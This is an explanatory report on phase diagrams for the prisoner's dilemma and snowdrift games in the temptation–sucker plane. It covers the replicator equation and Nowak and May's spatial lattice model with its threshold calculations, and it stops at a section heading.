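# Phase diagrams of the prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift games in the temptation–sucker plane

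## The games, the payoff plane and the outcome in a well-mixed population

Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members play simple games with one another and spread their strategies, by reproduction or imitation, at rates that depend on their payoffs. John Maynard Smith and other biologists adapted it in the 1970s from the game theory of economists. One of its long-standing problems is to explain why cooperation persists. Helping benefits someone else but leaves the helper worse off, so helpers ought to disappear from a population where successful strategies spread, yet they often don't.

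The smallest games that pose this problem have two players, each of whom either cooperates or defects. In a symmetric game both players have the same options and payoffs, and after a simple rescaling two numbers describe any such game. Each game is then a point in a plane, and colouring every point by what a population playing that game ends up doing gives a phase diagram. Physicists use the term for charts of where a substance is solid, liquid or gas. Here the phases are regions with one kind of long-run outcome, and the phase boundaries are the lines where the outcome changes. The prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game occupy two neighbouring regions, and most of the research has been on those two.

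### Four payoffs

Two collectors agree to swap stamps by post. Each has to send an envelope before the other's arrives, and can put the promised stamp in it or leave it empty. Each values the stamp they would receive at 3 and the one they would give up at 1. If both send stamps, each gets 2. If neither does, both get 0. If only one does, that collector gets −1 and the other gets 3.

Two cooperators each get the reward R (here 2), and two defectors each get the punishment P (0). When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets the temptation T (3) and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S (−1). A game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. The empty envelope yields 1 more whatever the other collector does, so two collectors who reason this way both end up with 0 when each could have had 2. Hauert (2004), in *Cooperation in structured populations*, wrote the general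 version with a benefit b to the receiver and a cost c to the giver, so R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0.

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, treat the payoffs as reductions in sentence: 5 for a suspect who confesses and incriminates a silent partner, 3 each if both keep silent, 1 each if both confess, and 0 for a suspect who keeps silent while the other confesses. A suspect cooperates with the other by keeping silent.

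The snowdrift game, which Robert Sugden described in 1986, starts with two drivers stuck on either side of a drift. Each can shovel or stay in the car. If both shovel, they share the work; if only one does, both still get home; and if neither does, both stay stuck. If b is the value of getting home and c is the effort of clearing the whole drift, then R = b − c/2, S = b − c, T = b and P = 0. In an experiment by Kümmerli and colleagues, the payoffs were 300 for letting the other driver do all the work, 200 for sharing it, 100 for shovelling alone and 0 if neither shovelled, according to the Phys.org article *'Snowdrift' game tops 'Prisoner's Dilemma' in explaining cooperation*. This fits b = 300 and c = 200.

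The snowdrift game differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the order of S and P. Shovelling alone beats being stuck, so S is greater than P and the order is T > R > S > P. A player whose partner defects therefore does better by cooperating, and the best reply is always the opposite of what the other driver does. Game theorists also call this game chicken, and biologists call it hawk–dove, after the model of animal conflict that Maynard Smith and George Price published in 1973. In that model, two doves share a resource, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks fight until one is injured.

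### From four payoffs to two

Only differences between payoffs matter for who does better than whom, so one can subtract P from all four numbers. One can then divide them all by R − P, which merely changes the unit. The result has R = 1 and P = 0, with

T = (old T − P) / (R − P)  and  S = (old S − P) / (R − P).

This needs R > P. Where mutual defection pays better than mutual cooperation, swapping the labels of the two strategies restores the condition.

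Robert Axelrod's work on repeated games made the prisoners' payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 famous. They become T = (5 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 2 and S = (0 − 1)/(3 − 1) = −0.5. The stamp swap, with 3, 2, 0 and −1, becomes T = 1.5 and S = −0.5. The drivers' 300, 200, 100 and 0 become T = 1.5 and S = 0.5. So the collectors' and drivers' games have the same temptation and differ only in the sign of S.

A stamp swap with benefit b and cost c has T = 1 + r and S = −r, where r = c/(b − c), so it lies on the line S = 1 − T. (Hauert's page has r = c/b here, but dividing b by b − c gives 1 + c/(b − c).) A snowdrift game with shared shovelling has T = 1 + r and S = 1 − r, where r is now c/(2b − c), so it lies on the line S = 2 − T. Studies that use one of these one-parameter versions cover only a single line in the plane, which may explain some of the apparent disagreements between their results.

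Nowak and Sigmund (1999), in *Games on Grids*, called the rescaling standard practice and said that it does not change the game's structure or dynamics. This is true of the well-mixed model below, except that rescaling changes the speed of the dynamics. The claim needs a small qualification for the Fermi rule, one of the copying rules used on lattices, because rescaling the payoffs under that rule is equivalent to changing the amount of noise.

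Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, divided the plane into 12 regions, one for each possible ranking of the four payoffs. The lines T = 0, T = 1, S = 0 and S = 1 cut the plane into nine pieces, and the diagonal T = S splits three of those in two. On EvoLudo, the website that hosts his tutorials, Hauert named seven of the regions, including the prisoner's dilemma, chicken, stag hunt, harmony, leader and battle of the sexes. He left the other five unnamed because he considered them less interesting.

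In this report, T is on the horizontal axis and S on the vertical one, as in Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*. Hauert's figures have the axes swapped, so they match this layout when reflected about the diagonal from lower left to upper right. The prisoner's dilemma is at the upper left in Hauert's maps and at the lower right here.

### The replicator equation

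In a well-mixed population everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Suppose a fraction x of the players always cooperate and the rest always defect. A player then meets a cooperator with probability x and a defector with probability 1 − x, and the average payoffs of the two types are

f_C = x + S(1 − x)
f_D = Tx.

The defectors' payoff has only one term because two defectors earn P = 0 from each other.

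How does x change? The usual answer is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, derive it from one postulate, that each type grows per head at a rate equal to its own payoff minus the population's average. The average is x·f_C + (1 − x)·f_D, and subtracting it from f_C leaves (1 − x)(f_C − f_D). Hence

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D) = x(1 − x)[S − (S + T − 1)x].

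The equation makes the strong assumptions that the population is infinite, its members meet at random, nobody mutates, and growth is proportional to the payoff difference.

The population stops changing where the right-hand side is zero. That happens at x = 0, where nobody cooperates, at x = 1, where everybody does, and where the square bracket vanishes, at

x* = S / (S + T − 1).

The bracket is the cooperators' advantage over the defectors, and it changes linearly from S to 1 − T as x goes from 0 to 1. The signs of these two end values determine almost everything about the well-mixed diagram. A few cooperators among defectors meet almost only defectors and earn about S each, while the defectors earn about 0, so the cooperators increase exactly when S > 0. A few defectors among cooperators earn about T while the cooperators earn about 1, so the defectors increase exactly when T > 1. If S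 and 1 − T have the same sign, the advantage never reaches zero and one strategy does better at every x. If the signs differ, the advantage is zero at one point, x*.

So the lines S = 0 and T = 1 divide the plane into four quadrants.

| Region | Position | x = 0 | x* | x = 1 | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: T > 1, S < 0 | lower right | stable | not between 0 and 1 | unstable | everyone defects |
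| Snowdrift: T > 1, S > 0 | upper right | unstable | stable | unstable | a mixture, with x* cooperating |
| Stag hunt: T < 1, S < 0 | lower left | stable | unstable | stable | all or nothing, depending on the start |
| Harmony: T < 1, S > 0 | upper left | unstable | not between 0 and 1 | stable | everyone cooperates |

The snowdrift game proper stops at S = 1. The leader and battle of the sexes games lie above that line, and the equation predicts the same kind of mixture for them. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that no other outcomes are possible with two strategies, except in the degenerate game where every mixture is a rest point. In this plane, that game is the point T = 1, S = 0, where the four quadrants meet.

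Axelrod's game, at T = 2 and S = −0.5, shows how poorly cooperators do in the lower right quadrant. The formula for x* gives −1, which is not a possible frequency. Even when nine in ten players cooperate, a cooperator earns 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 on average and a defector earns 1.8. For the stamp swap, and for every game on the line S = 1 − T, the denominator of x* is zero and the cooperators' disadvantage is the same at every x.

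For the drivers, with T = 1.5 and S = 0.5, x* = 0.5/(0.5 + 1.5 − 1) = 0.5. When a fifth of the population shovels, a shoveller earns 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 and a sitter earns 0.3, so shovelling spreads. When four fifths shovel, a shoveller earns 0.9 and a sitter 1.2, so shovelling declines. At one half both earn 0.75, less than the 1 that everyone would earn if all of them shovelled. For all shared snowdrifts, where T = 1 + r and S = 1 − r, the formula reduces to x* = 1 − r. The formula also applies to games with other payoffs once they are rescaled. Roca and colleagues give a hawk–dove game in which two doves get 3 each, a dove facing a hawk gets 1 while the hawk gets 5, and two hawks get nothing. Its equilibrium has one third doves. Rescaling gives T = 5/3 and S = 1/3, so x* is also 1/3.

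The stag hunt is named after a parable of Rousseau's in which two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Roca and colleagues use payoffs of 6 each for hunting the stag together, 5 for leaving a partner who stays, 2 each if both hunt hares, and 1 for staying when the partner leaves. Subtracting 2 and dividing by 4 gives T = 0.75 and S = −0.25, so x* = −0.25/(−0.25 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.5. This is the same value as for the drivers, but here the equilibrium is unstable. With 60 per cent cooperating, a cooperator earns 0.5 and a defector 0.45, and the population moves to full cooperation. With 40 per cent cooperating, a cooperator earns 0.25 and a defector 0.3, and cooperation dies out.

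The two worked games have the same x* because they lie on the same straight line through the corner T = 1, S = 0. Rearranging the formula gives the line for any x* as S = (T − 1)·x*/(1 − x*). For x* = 0.5 this is S = T − 1, which runs through the snowdrift quadrant above the corner and the stag hunt quadrant below it. In the snowdrift quadrant, these lines are contours of the final cooperator frequency, which falls smoothly to 0 as S approaches 0 and rises smoothly to 1 as T approaches 1, so there is no jump at the quadrant's edges. In the stag hunt quadrant, each line is the phase boundary for one starting mixture, with full cooperation above it and full defection below. If a fifth of the population cooperates at the start, the boundary is S = 0.25(T − 1), and nearly the whole stag hunt square goes to defection. If four fifths cooperate at the start, the boundary is S = 4(T − 1).

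Roca and colleagues checked this by simulating populations in which every player was connected to every other, starting with a fifth, a third or two thirds of the players cooperating. The results agreed with the equation, and the outcome depended on the initial fraction of cooperators only in the stag hunt games.

On the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, where S = 0 and T > 1, x* equals 0. In this weak prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator who meets a defector earns 0, the same as a defector who meets another defector. Cooperators still vanish, but slowly. For small x the equation becomes dx/dt ≈ −(T − 1)x², so their share shrinks roughly as 1/((T − 1)t), whereas for S < 0 it shrinks exponentially. A small advantage from another source is most likely to save cooperators on this border.

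### Players on a lattice

Instead of meeting at random, players can have fixed positions. On a square lattice, each player occupies one site and plays only its neighbours. The edges usually wrap round, so every site has the same number of neighbours. The von Neumann neighbourhood consists of the four sites to the north, south, east and west, and the Moore neighbourhood adds the four diagonal sites. In some models players also play against themselves. A player's score is the sum of its payoffs from all these games, and after scoring it may copy another player's strategy.

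Three copying rules account for most of the diagrams.

- Under the best-takes-over rule, each player copies the highest-scoring player among itself and its neighbours. Roca and colleagues call it unconditional imitation. Chance plays no part in it. In Hauert's version a player who faces a tie keeps its own strategy.
- Under the replicator rule, a player looks at one neighbour chosen at random. If the neighbour scored more, the player copies it with probability equal to the difference in scores divided by a constant, which Roca and colleagues set at the number of neighbours times [max(1, T) − min(0, S)] so that the result never exceeds 1. A player never copies a neighbour that did worse.
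- Under the Fermi rule, a player again looks at one random neighbour and copies it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(payoff difference)/K)), where K is the noise. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A small K makes the choice nearly certain, and with a large K players often copy someone who did worse. Many papers write β for 1/K.

A calculation adapted from one of Nowak and Sigmund's shows how a lattice changes the payoffs. Cooperators fill the left half of a large lattice with Moore neighbourhoods, and defectors fill the right half, with a straight vertical border between them. With T = 1.2 and S = −0.1, a mild prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator at the border has five cooperating neighbours and three defecting ones, and scores 5 − 0.3 = 4.7. A defector at the border has three cooperating neighbours and scores 3.6. Cooperators further back score 8 and defectors further back score 0.

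Under best-takes-over, the border defector earns 3.6 and its best neighbour, a cooperator, earns 4.7, so it becomes a cooperator. The border cooperator keeps cooperating because the cooperator behind it earns 8. Cooperation therefore advances by one column, although it would soon die out in a well-mixed population. Under the replicator rule, the border defector copies a cooperator only if it picks one of its three cooperating neighbours at random, and then with probability 1.1/10.4, about 11 per cent. Under the Fermi rule with K = 1, that probability is 75 per cent, but a border cooperator that picks a defecting neighbour also becomes a defector with probability 25 per cent.

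The remaining choice is when players revise their strategies. With synchronous updating, all players score and then all revise together, as in a species whose generations do not overlap. With asynchronous updating, one randomly chosen player revises at a time, and Hauert defines a generation as a number of such revisions equal to the number of sites. At the border above, synchronous updating converts the whole column of defectors at once. Asynchronous updating converts a single defector first, which changes the scores its neighbours compare. The next defector in the column now has four cooperating neighbours and scores 4.8, while the best cooperator beside it scores 5.8, so that defector converts too. In other games, the changed scores can stop the next defector from converting.

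Hauert pointed out that lattice games quickly become too complex to analyse by hand. Whether a site changes depends on its neighbours' scores, which depend in turn on the neighbours' neighbours, so a player's next move depends on 13 sites with the von Neumann neighbourhood and 25 with the Moore neighbourhood. Thirteen sites can hold 8,192 different patterns of cooperators and defectors, and 25 can hold more than 33 million. Most lattice diagrams therefore come from simulation.

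The copying rules also connect lattices to the replicator equation. When everyone can meet everyone under the replicator rule, cooperators and defectors meet at a rate proportional to x(1 − x), and the player with the lower payoff switches with a probability proportional to the payoff difference, |f_C − f_D|. The net flow is x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D) up to a constant, which is the replicator equation. The Fermi rule replaces the difference by tanh((f_C − f_D)/2K), which has the same sign, so in a large population the rest points and their stability are unchanged. Under best-takes-over, if everyone can see everyone and all revise at once, the whole population adopts whichever strategy is ahead, so a snowdrift game ends with everyone playing the same strategy after one step. The diagram therefore depends a little on how players copy, even without any geometry.

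### What people expected before 1992

Before 1992 the accepted explanations for cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma were relatedness, worked out by William Hamilton, and repeated encounters, proposed by Robert Trivers and popularised by Axelrod. If the same two players are likely to meet again and recognise each other, strategies that answer defection with defection can persist. A single anonymous round gives no opportunity to retaliate, and under the replicator equation any population that starts with some defectors evolves to full defection.

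In a chapter of *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod put players on a grid, one per cell. Each played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours and then copied the strategy of the most successful one. He showed that a strategy could resist takeover at least as easily on the grid as in a mixed population. He also placed a single unconditional defector among players of tit for tat, who cooperate in the first round and then repeat their partner's last move. Defectors spread in snowflake shapes, leaving islands of cooperators.

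According to Nowak and Sigmund, the grid mattered to Axelrod mainly because it kept partners together, so a defector could not escape retaliation. They also noticed that he had set the chance of a further round as low as one third, for an average of 1.5 rounds per game, and thought that in retrospect one could have guessed from this that cooperators might survive without repetition. Hardly anyone drew that conclusion at the time. Players who always cooperate have no memory and cannot retaliate, and they were expected to die out at every point with T > 1 and S < 0, from Axelrod's (2, −0.5) up to the games beside the corner (1, 0), where defecting gains almost nothing.

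## Nowak and May's lattice and the line S = 0, 1992–1993

In 1992 the theoretical biologists Martin Nowak and Robert May, then at Oxford, put such players on a square lattice and found that cooperators survived. They published the result in *Nature* as *Evolutionary Games and Spatial Chaos*. Their longer 1993 paper, *The Spatial Dilemmas of Evolution*, catalogued static, chaotic and symmetrical patterns. Most later diagrams for lattices build on this model or were drawn to challenge it.

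### The rules

May set out the model in *Necessity and Chance*, the written version of a lecture he gave in January 1994. Each site of an n × n lattice holds one player without memory, who either always cooperates or always defects. In every generation, each player plays one game with each of its eight Moore neighbours and one with itself. All sites then update at once by the best-takes-over rule, so a given starting pattern always leads to the same history.

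The payoffs are R = 1, T = b, and S = P = 0. Since S is fixed at 0 and b is above 1, the model covers a single line of the plane, the weak prisoner's dilemma. On this line, cooperators in a well-mixed population slowly die out.

May thought the game against oneself was reasonable if each site represents an organised group that holds a territory. Kolotev, Malyutin and colleagues (2017) interpreted it the same way in *Dynamic fractals in spatial evolutionary games*, with the extra game representing dealings inside the group. This game gives a cooperator 1 more point and a defector nothing, so it helps cooperators and moves every important threshold.

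### Why the outcome changes in steps

A cooperator's score in this model is the number of cooperators among itself and its neighbours, from 1 to 9. A defector's score is b times the number of its cooperating neighbours, so it is 0, b, 2b and so on up to 8b. Players look only at which score is highest. Changing b therefore affects the game only when it changes the result of a comparison, such as whether 5b is more than 9. This happens only where b passes a ratio of two small whole numbers, in this case 9/5.

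Wu, Fu and Wang (2022), in *Evolutionary games and spatial periodicity*, listed the 13 such ratios between 1 and 2: 9/8, 8/7, 7/6, 6/5, 5/4, 9/7, 4/3, 7/5, 3/2, 8/5, 5/3, 7/4 and 9/5. Changing b between two neighbouring ratios has no effect, so two runs that start from the same pattern, one with b = 1.81 and the other with b = 1.99, remain identical at every step. The cooperator frequency is therefore a step function of b. Alfaro and Sanjuán (2023), in *Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games*, plotted it for a lattice of 999 × 999 sites and distinguished 14 levels where they expected 15, but could not explain the missing one.

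The same reasoning applies just off the line, because a small enough change in S shifts the scores without changing their order, unless b lies exactly at one of the ratios. A strict prisoner's dilemma needs S below P, whereas Nowak and May's game has them equal. May reported that setting P to a small positive number ε makes no substantive difference. After rescaling to P = 0, this amounts to moving S slightly below 0. Szabó and Fáth (2007) also noted in their review *Evolutionary games on graphs* that games with a slightly negative S behave like the weak version. Each interval on the line therefore belongs to a region that extends down into the prisoner's dilemma and up into the snowdrift game. Hauert mapped those regions a decade later.

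### Corners and edges

Two of the comparisons decide most of what happens. They are easiest to follow without the game against oneself.

A large square block of defectors surrounded by cooperators grows at its corners when b > 8/5. A defector at a corner has five cooperating neighbours and scores 5b. The cooperators around that corner touch one or two defectors and score 7 or 6, but each also touches a cooperator further out that has no defecting neighbours and scores 8. They therefore switch to defection only if 5b > 8.

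Along a flat side of the block, the neighbour counts are the same as at the straight border in the earlier example, so a defector scores 3b and the cooperators opposite score 5. If b < 5/3, the defectors on the edge copy the cooperators, and the block loses a layer on each side.

When the temptation is between 8/5 and 5/3, defectors spread from corners while cooperators advance along straight fronts, and neither strategy can eliminate the other.

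If each player also plays against itself, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators scores 9 instead of 8, a cooperator on a flat edge scores 6 instead of 5, and defectors' scores do not change. The corner condition becomes 5b > 9 and the edge condition 3b < 6, so the thresholds move to 9/5 and 2. The same counting gives the other comparisons in this table, all for Moore neighbourhoods and S = 0.

| Event | Without self-interaction | With self-interaction |
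|---|---|---|
| A lone defector converts its neighbours | 8b > 8, so b > 1 | 8b > 9, so b > 9/8 |
| A large defector square grows at the corners | 5b > 8, so b > 8/5 | 5b > 9, so b > 9/5 |
| Cooperators advance along a flat edge | 3b < 5, so b < 5/3 | 3b < 6, so b < 2 |
| A 2 × 2 block of cooperators grows | 2b < 3, so b < 3/2 | 2b < 4, so b < 2 |
| A 3 × 3 block of cooperators survives | 3b < 8, so b < 8/3 | 3b < 9, so b < 3 |

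Publications quote different ranges of b for the same phenomenon because some include each player's game against itself and others don't. The 1992 paper and May's lecture include it and put the interesting range at 1.8 < b < 2. Nowak's textbook *Evolutionary Dynamics* (2006) leaves it out and gives 8/5 < b < 5/3, but keeps a few numbers from the older version. It lists 9/5 among its transition points, and its account of the growing defector square assumes 5b > 9 and 3b < 6. The first condition fails at b = 1.65, within the book's own range, where 5b is 8.25. Without the game against oneself, the correct conditions are 5b > 8 and 3b < 5.

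Self-interaction shifts the range in which both strategies spread along the axis and makes it three times as wide, 0.2 against 0.067. A 2 × 2 block of cooperators grows throughout this wider range, but without self-interaction such a block dies and cooperators need a somewhat larger group to start from.

### Defector networks below the corner threshold

Nowak's book shows a 100 × 100 lattice with wrapped edges and no self-interaction for seven values of b. In the first picture, cooperators fill the lattice except for specks and lines of surviving defectors.

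The specks come from lone defectors. Just above b = 1, a lone defector scores 8b, more than any nearby cooperator, and converts all eight neighbours. In the resulting 3 × 3 block, the corners score 5b, the middle of each side 3b and the centre 0. If b < 6/5, the surrounding cooperators, who score up to 7, retake all eight sites, leaving a single defector, and the cycle repeats forever with a period of two generations. If b lies between 6/5 and 7/5, only the corners revert to cooperation at first, leaving a cross of five defectors that shrinks to one in the next generation. Between 7/5 and 8/5, the block does not change.

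The lines also change as b rises. At b = 1.10 they are short, separate and static, and at 1.15 their ends flicker. By 1.24 they have begun to join, and at 1.35 they form a network that pulses between one and three sites in thickness. At 1.55 the network is irregular and static again, and most sites are still cooperators.

With self-interaction the sequence is similar but starts with a range, 1 < b < 9/8, in which a lone defector scores between 8 and 9, so it keeps its site but wins no others. Wu and colleagues studied b = 1.751, where defectors who spread into a cooperating area soon have fewer cooperators to exploit, and the cooperators at the border, with other cooperators behind them, take the ground back. All the changes happen along thin stripes. On a 400 × 400 lattice that began with 60 per cent cooperators, the pattern took only 82 generations to enter a cycle that repeats every 840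 generations.

Cooperators hold a large majority in this part of the line. Kolotev and colleagues found average cooperator fractions of about 0.7 to 0.9 just below T = 9/5 in the version with self-interaction. The fraction depends on the starting mixture, because the network becomes fixed early and its shape reflects where the first defectors were.

### Shifting coexistence

The pattern changes abruptly at the corner threshold. In Kolotev and colleagues' runs, the cooperator frequency fell from 0.7–0.9 to about 0.3 as b passed 9/5. Blobs of both strategies replaced the web of thin lines, and they moved, grew and collided within a few generations. In Nowak's picture for b = 1.65, without self-interaction, defectors are the majority, and clusters of cooperators expand, break into pieces and vanish while new ones form.

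Some of these clusters move. Nowak describes a "walker", a group of ten cooperators that, for b between 3/2 and 5/3, moves through a field of defectors as if on two legs. A single walker leaves the field unchanged, but a collision between two can make cooperation spread rapidly, as can a single 3 × 3 block or 2 × 3 rectangle of cooperators.

The pattern keeps changing, but the share of cooperators stays nearly constant. May reported a share of 0.318 for the version with self-interaction, "for almost all starting proportions and configurations", and illustrated it with a 400 × 400 lattice that started with 60 per cent cooperators. Kolotev and colleagues ran 25 random starts for each value of b on lattices of up to 100 × 100 sites. They found the same average for b above 9/5, and the scatter between runs shrank as the lattice grew. Nowak's book gives about 0.30 without self-interaction.

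Runs that start with few cooperators may not reach the cooperator frequency of 0.318. When Wu and colleagues began with 5 per cent cooperators on a 400 × 400 lattice, one run entered a repeating cycle in the fourth generation, with only three small rotating clusters of cooperators left. Such a run never reaches 0.318 because too few clusters survive to collide. Szabó and Fáth's review reports that final frequencies vary widely when the starting frequency is low, even on a lattice of a million sites.

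The length of the run also matters. Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, simulated the version without self-interaction on 100 × 100 sites, with half the players cooperating at the start, and averaged 1,000 runs at generation 100. At b = 1.65 cooperators made up 0.21 of the population, well short of 0.30. This is probably because defectors wipe out nearly all the randomly scattered cooperators in the first few generations, and the few remaining groups had not always refilled the lattice by generation 100. The cooperator share was 0.43 at b = 1.60, which lies exactly on the corner threshold, where a corner defector and an interior cooperator both score 8.

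Alfaro and Sanjuán tested whether the lattice is chaotic by running two copies that initially differed in one player and counting the sites where they differed over time. Two unrelated patterns that each have a fraction p of cooperators differ on 2p(1 − p) of their sites, about 43 per cent for p = 0.318, and this served as the benchmark. For b between 1.8 and 2, the difference grew from one site to nearly this level. For all other values of b, it stayed at or close to zero. The growth took longer on larger lattices, roughly in proportion to the length of their sides. Both copies nevertheless ended with the same average share of cooperators, so one can forecast the frequency of cooperation in this range but not which sites will cooperate.

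### Where 12 ln 2 − 8 comes from

The dashed line that Nowak and May drew through their data is at 12 ln 2 − 8, or about 0.3178. They obtained this value from a different and much simpler starting pattern, a single defector in an infinite lattice of cooperators.

With b in the range where both strategies spread, the defector's descendants form a symmetrical figure. It extends by one site in each direction per generation, so after t generations it is 2t + 1 sites wide. Its outline is a full square whenever t is a power of 2. Between these generations, the corners keep growing and the sides erode.

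Follow the figure for i generations after one of these moments. Each corner has grown by i sites in every direction into a square about 2i sites wide, centred on the old corner. Cooperators have meanwhile eaten i layers into each side. The whole figure now measures 2t + 1 + 2i across, and in the middle of each side it has a bite 2i sites deep and 2t + 1 − 2i sites wide, full of cooperators. The four bites hold

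4 × 2i × (2t + 1 − 2i)

cooperators in a square of (2t + 1 + 2i)² sites. At i = t the bites have closed to a width of one site and the outline is square once more.

For a large figure, write s for i/t, which runs from 0 to 1 during one doubling. The share of cooperators is then 4s(1 − s)/(1 + s)². It rises from 0 to one half at s = 1/3 and sinks back to 0 at s = 1. Its average over the doubling is

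4 ∫₀¹ s(1 − s)/(1 + s)² ds.

With u = 1 + s the fraction under the integral becomes −1 + 3/u − 2/u², and its integral from u = 1 to u = 2 is 3 ln 2 − 2. Four times that is 12 ln 2 − 8.

May called this approximation crude because it counts only the four outer bites and treats everything else inside the outline as solid defection, whereas the real figure is full of smaller clusters of cooperators that move about and break up. Even so, it agreed with the simulated symmetrical figures much better than he and Nowak had expected. It also fits the irregular patterns that grow from random starts, which have no square outline, no doubling and no bites. May wrote that "we do not know" why, and none of the later studies described here explains it. The agreement may be partly luck, because the argument uses only the growth of corners and the erosion of sides. Both also occur without self-interaction,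 where the simulated frequency is nearer 0.30.

### Carpets and kaleidoscopes

The symmetrical figures did much to make the paper famous. May said they showed "every lace doily, rose window, or Persian carpet you can imagine". Because the rules treat all directions alike, a symmetrical start stays symmetrical. On an unlimited lattice the figure keeps growing and returns to a square outline in each generation whose number is a power of 2, with similar structures repeating inside it. Nowak and May called this a dynamic fractal. On a lattice of fixed size the figure reaches the edges and folds back on itself, changing in every generation, which they called an evolutionary kaleidoscope.

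Alfaro and Sanjuán disputed the word fractal. A fractal has similar structure at all scales, but on a lattice of 999 × 999 sites they saw clusters of about the same size everywhere. They also measured the dimension of the boundary between cooperators and defectors by covering it with boxes of different sizes, and got 2. Kolotev and colleagues had found the same value for random starts, on both sides of 9/5, and took this as a sign that the boundary is a random fractal that fills the plane. But any pattern whose clusters have a fixed typical size would also give 2, since its boundary takes up a constant share of the sites, so the measurement is weak evidence for a fractal. Both studies looked at lattices that the pattern had already filled. The name better suits the growing figure, which returns to a square at every doubling.

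Nowak and May's kaleidoscopes eventually repeat, because a finite lattice has a finite number of patterns and each pattern determines the next. Wu and colleagues proved this for any finite population graph and a wide class of games under deterministic copying, excluding payoffs at which scores tie. They then ran Nowak and May's own example, which starts from one defector at the centre of a 99 × 99 lattice with fixed edges and b between 1.8 and 2. After 1,016,833,950 generations it entered a cycle of four patterns, in which 16 groups of six cooperators rotate among defectors. The 96 cooperators make up 0.0098 of the 9,801 players, far below Nowak and May's figure of 0.318.

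Wu and colleagues concluded that the ranges below and above b = 1.8 do not differ in essence, since play ends in a cycle or a fixed pattern in both. The distinction still matters because this takes far longer above 1.8. On 20 × 20 sites, one of their runs above 1.8 began its cycle at generation 449. On 30 × 30 sites, a cycle or fixed pattern typically took between a million and some tens of millions of generations to appear, and on 400 × 400 sites no cycle had appeared after 1.5 million. Below 1.8, the 400 × 400 lattice needed thousands of generations at most. The cooperator frequency of 0.318 therefore describes a transient, but on large lattices the transient outlasts every simulation, and Nowak's book says it could outlast the universe. The cooperator frequencies in phase diagrams for b above 1.8 are averages over such transients.

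### Frozen blocks above the edge threshold

Once 3b exceeds 5 in the version without self-interaction, a defector on a flat edge outscores the cooperators opposite and stops copying them. The cooperators on the edge don't change either, because each touches an interior cooperator who scores 8, which a defector on a flat edge cannot beat unless b exceeds 8/3. Straight fronts therefore don't move. The smallest group of cooperators that can last is a 3 × 3 block, in which every member touches the centre. Nowak's picture for b = 1.70 shows a static lattice of defectors with a few such clusters.

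The number of blocks depends entirely on the initial state, since none can form or grow later. Segovia-Martin found that at b = 1.67, just past the threshold, the average frequency of cooperators after 100 generations was about 0.0002, and every lasting cluster was a full rectangle of at least 3 × 3. That frequency is about two cooperators on 10,000 sites, and the smallest lasting cluster has nine, so most of his 1,000 runs must have ended with no cooperators. He attributes the collapse near 5/3 to smaller clusters losing their stability, not to rectangular blocks losing the capacity to grow. This is hard to reconcile with the neighbour count, by which blocks stop growing at exactly 5/3. Once no block can grow, rare survivors can no longer refill the lattice, and that alone would produce the drop.

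He also ran the game on a random network in which every player has eight neighbours, as on the lattice, but a player's neighbours are rarely neighbours of each other. The frequency of cooperators was still about 0.92 at b = 1.10 but fell to 0.19 by b = 1.45, where the lattice was still mostly cooperative. Having few partners is evidently not enough to sustain cooperation at that value of b. Cooperators do well on the lattice because their partners are also partners of one another, so a compact group can have members with no defecting neighbours.

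### Four neighbours

With the von Neumann neighbourhood and no self-interaction, an interior cooperator scores 4, a cooperator on a flat edge scores 3, and the defector opposite it scores b. Flat fronts of cooperators therefore advance for every b up to 3. The thresholds between 1 and 2 come from defectors with more than one cooperating neighbour.

A defector at the tip of a line has three cooperating neighbours, so it scores 3b and converts them if 3b > 4, or b > 4/3. A defector at the corner of a block has two cooperating neighbours, which score 3 each, and itself scores 2b. It becomes a cooperator if b < 3/2, remains a defector if b > 3/2, and converts its neighbours only if 2b > 4, or b > 2.

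Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein (2002), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived the same three numbers by working out which configurations at a border can invade which. They predict large domains of cooperators below 4/3, spatial chaos between 4/3 and 3/2, where lines grow at their tips while blocks crumble at their corners, and small clusters of cooperators between 3/2 and 2. In Nowak's book, cooperating clusters in the range from 3/2 to 2 keep expanding sideways and up and down until they form a rectangular "railway" network. Nowak's account is correct for the line S = 0, where a cooperator at the corner of a block scores 2 and the defector beside it scores less, so blocks keep growing. The game that Schweitzer and colleagues simulated in this range had an S well below 0 after rescaling, and there the corner cooperators score less than the defectors beside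 them.

Here the outcome is less clearly independent of the starting pattern. Aydogmus (2026), in *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities*, flipped a few sites of a random 50 × 50 pattern under these rules and measured how far the changes spread in one generation. The boundaries of the chaotic area followed lines on which two competing players score the same, as expected from the neighbour counts. However, which of these lines mattered depended on the starting share of cooperators, and a chaotic corridor appeared at 50 per cent that was absent at 20 and 80 per cent.

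On a hexagonal lattice with six neighbours, cooperators and defectors still coexist for some values of b, but Nowak found no shifting equilibrium there. Players scattered at random over the plane also settled into fairly static patterns.

May conceded that the carpets have no direct biological significance, because a single asymmetric site or a little randomness in the copying destroys them. He claimed more significance for the coexistence of cooperators and defectors, which he and Nowak had by then also found when sites were irregularly placed, when chance affected who won a site, and when players revised their strategies one at a time. The last result answered Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance, who had argued in 1993 that cooperators survived only because all the players changed at once.

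## The dispute over simultaneous updating, 1993–1994

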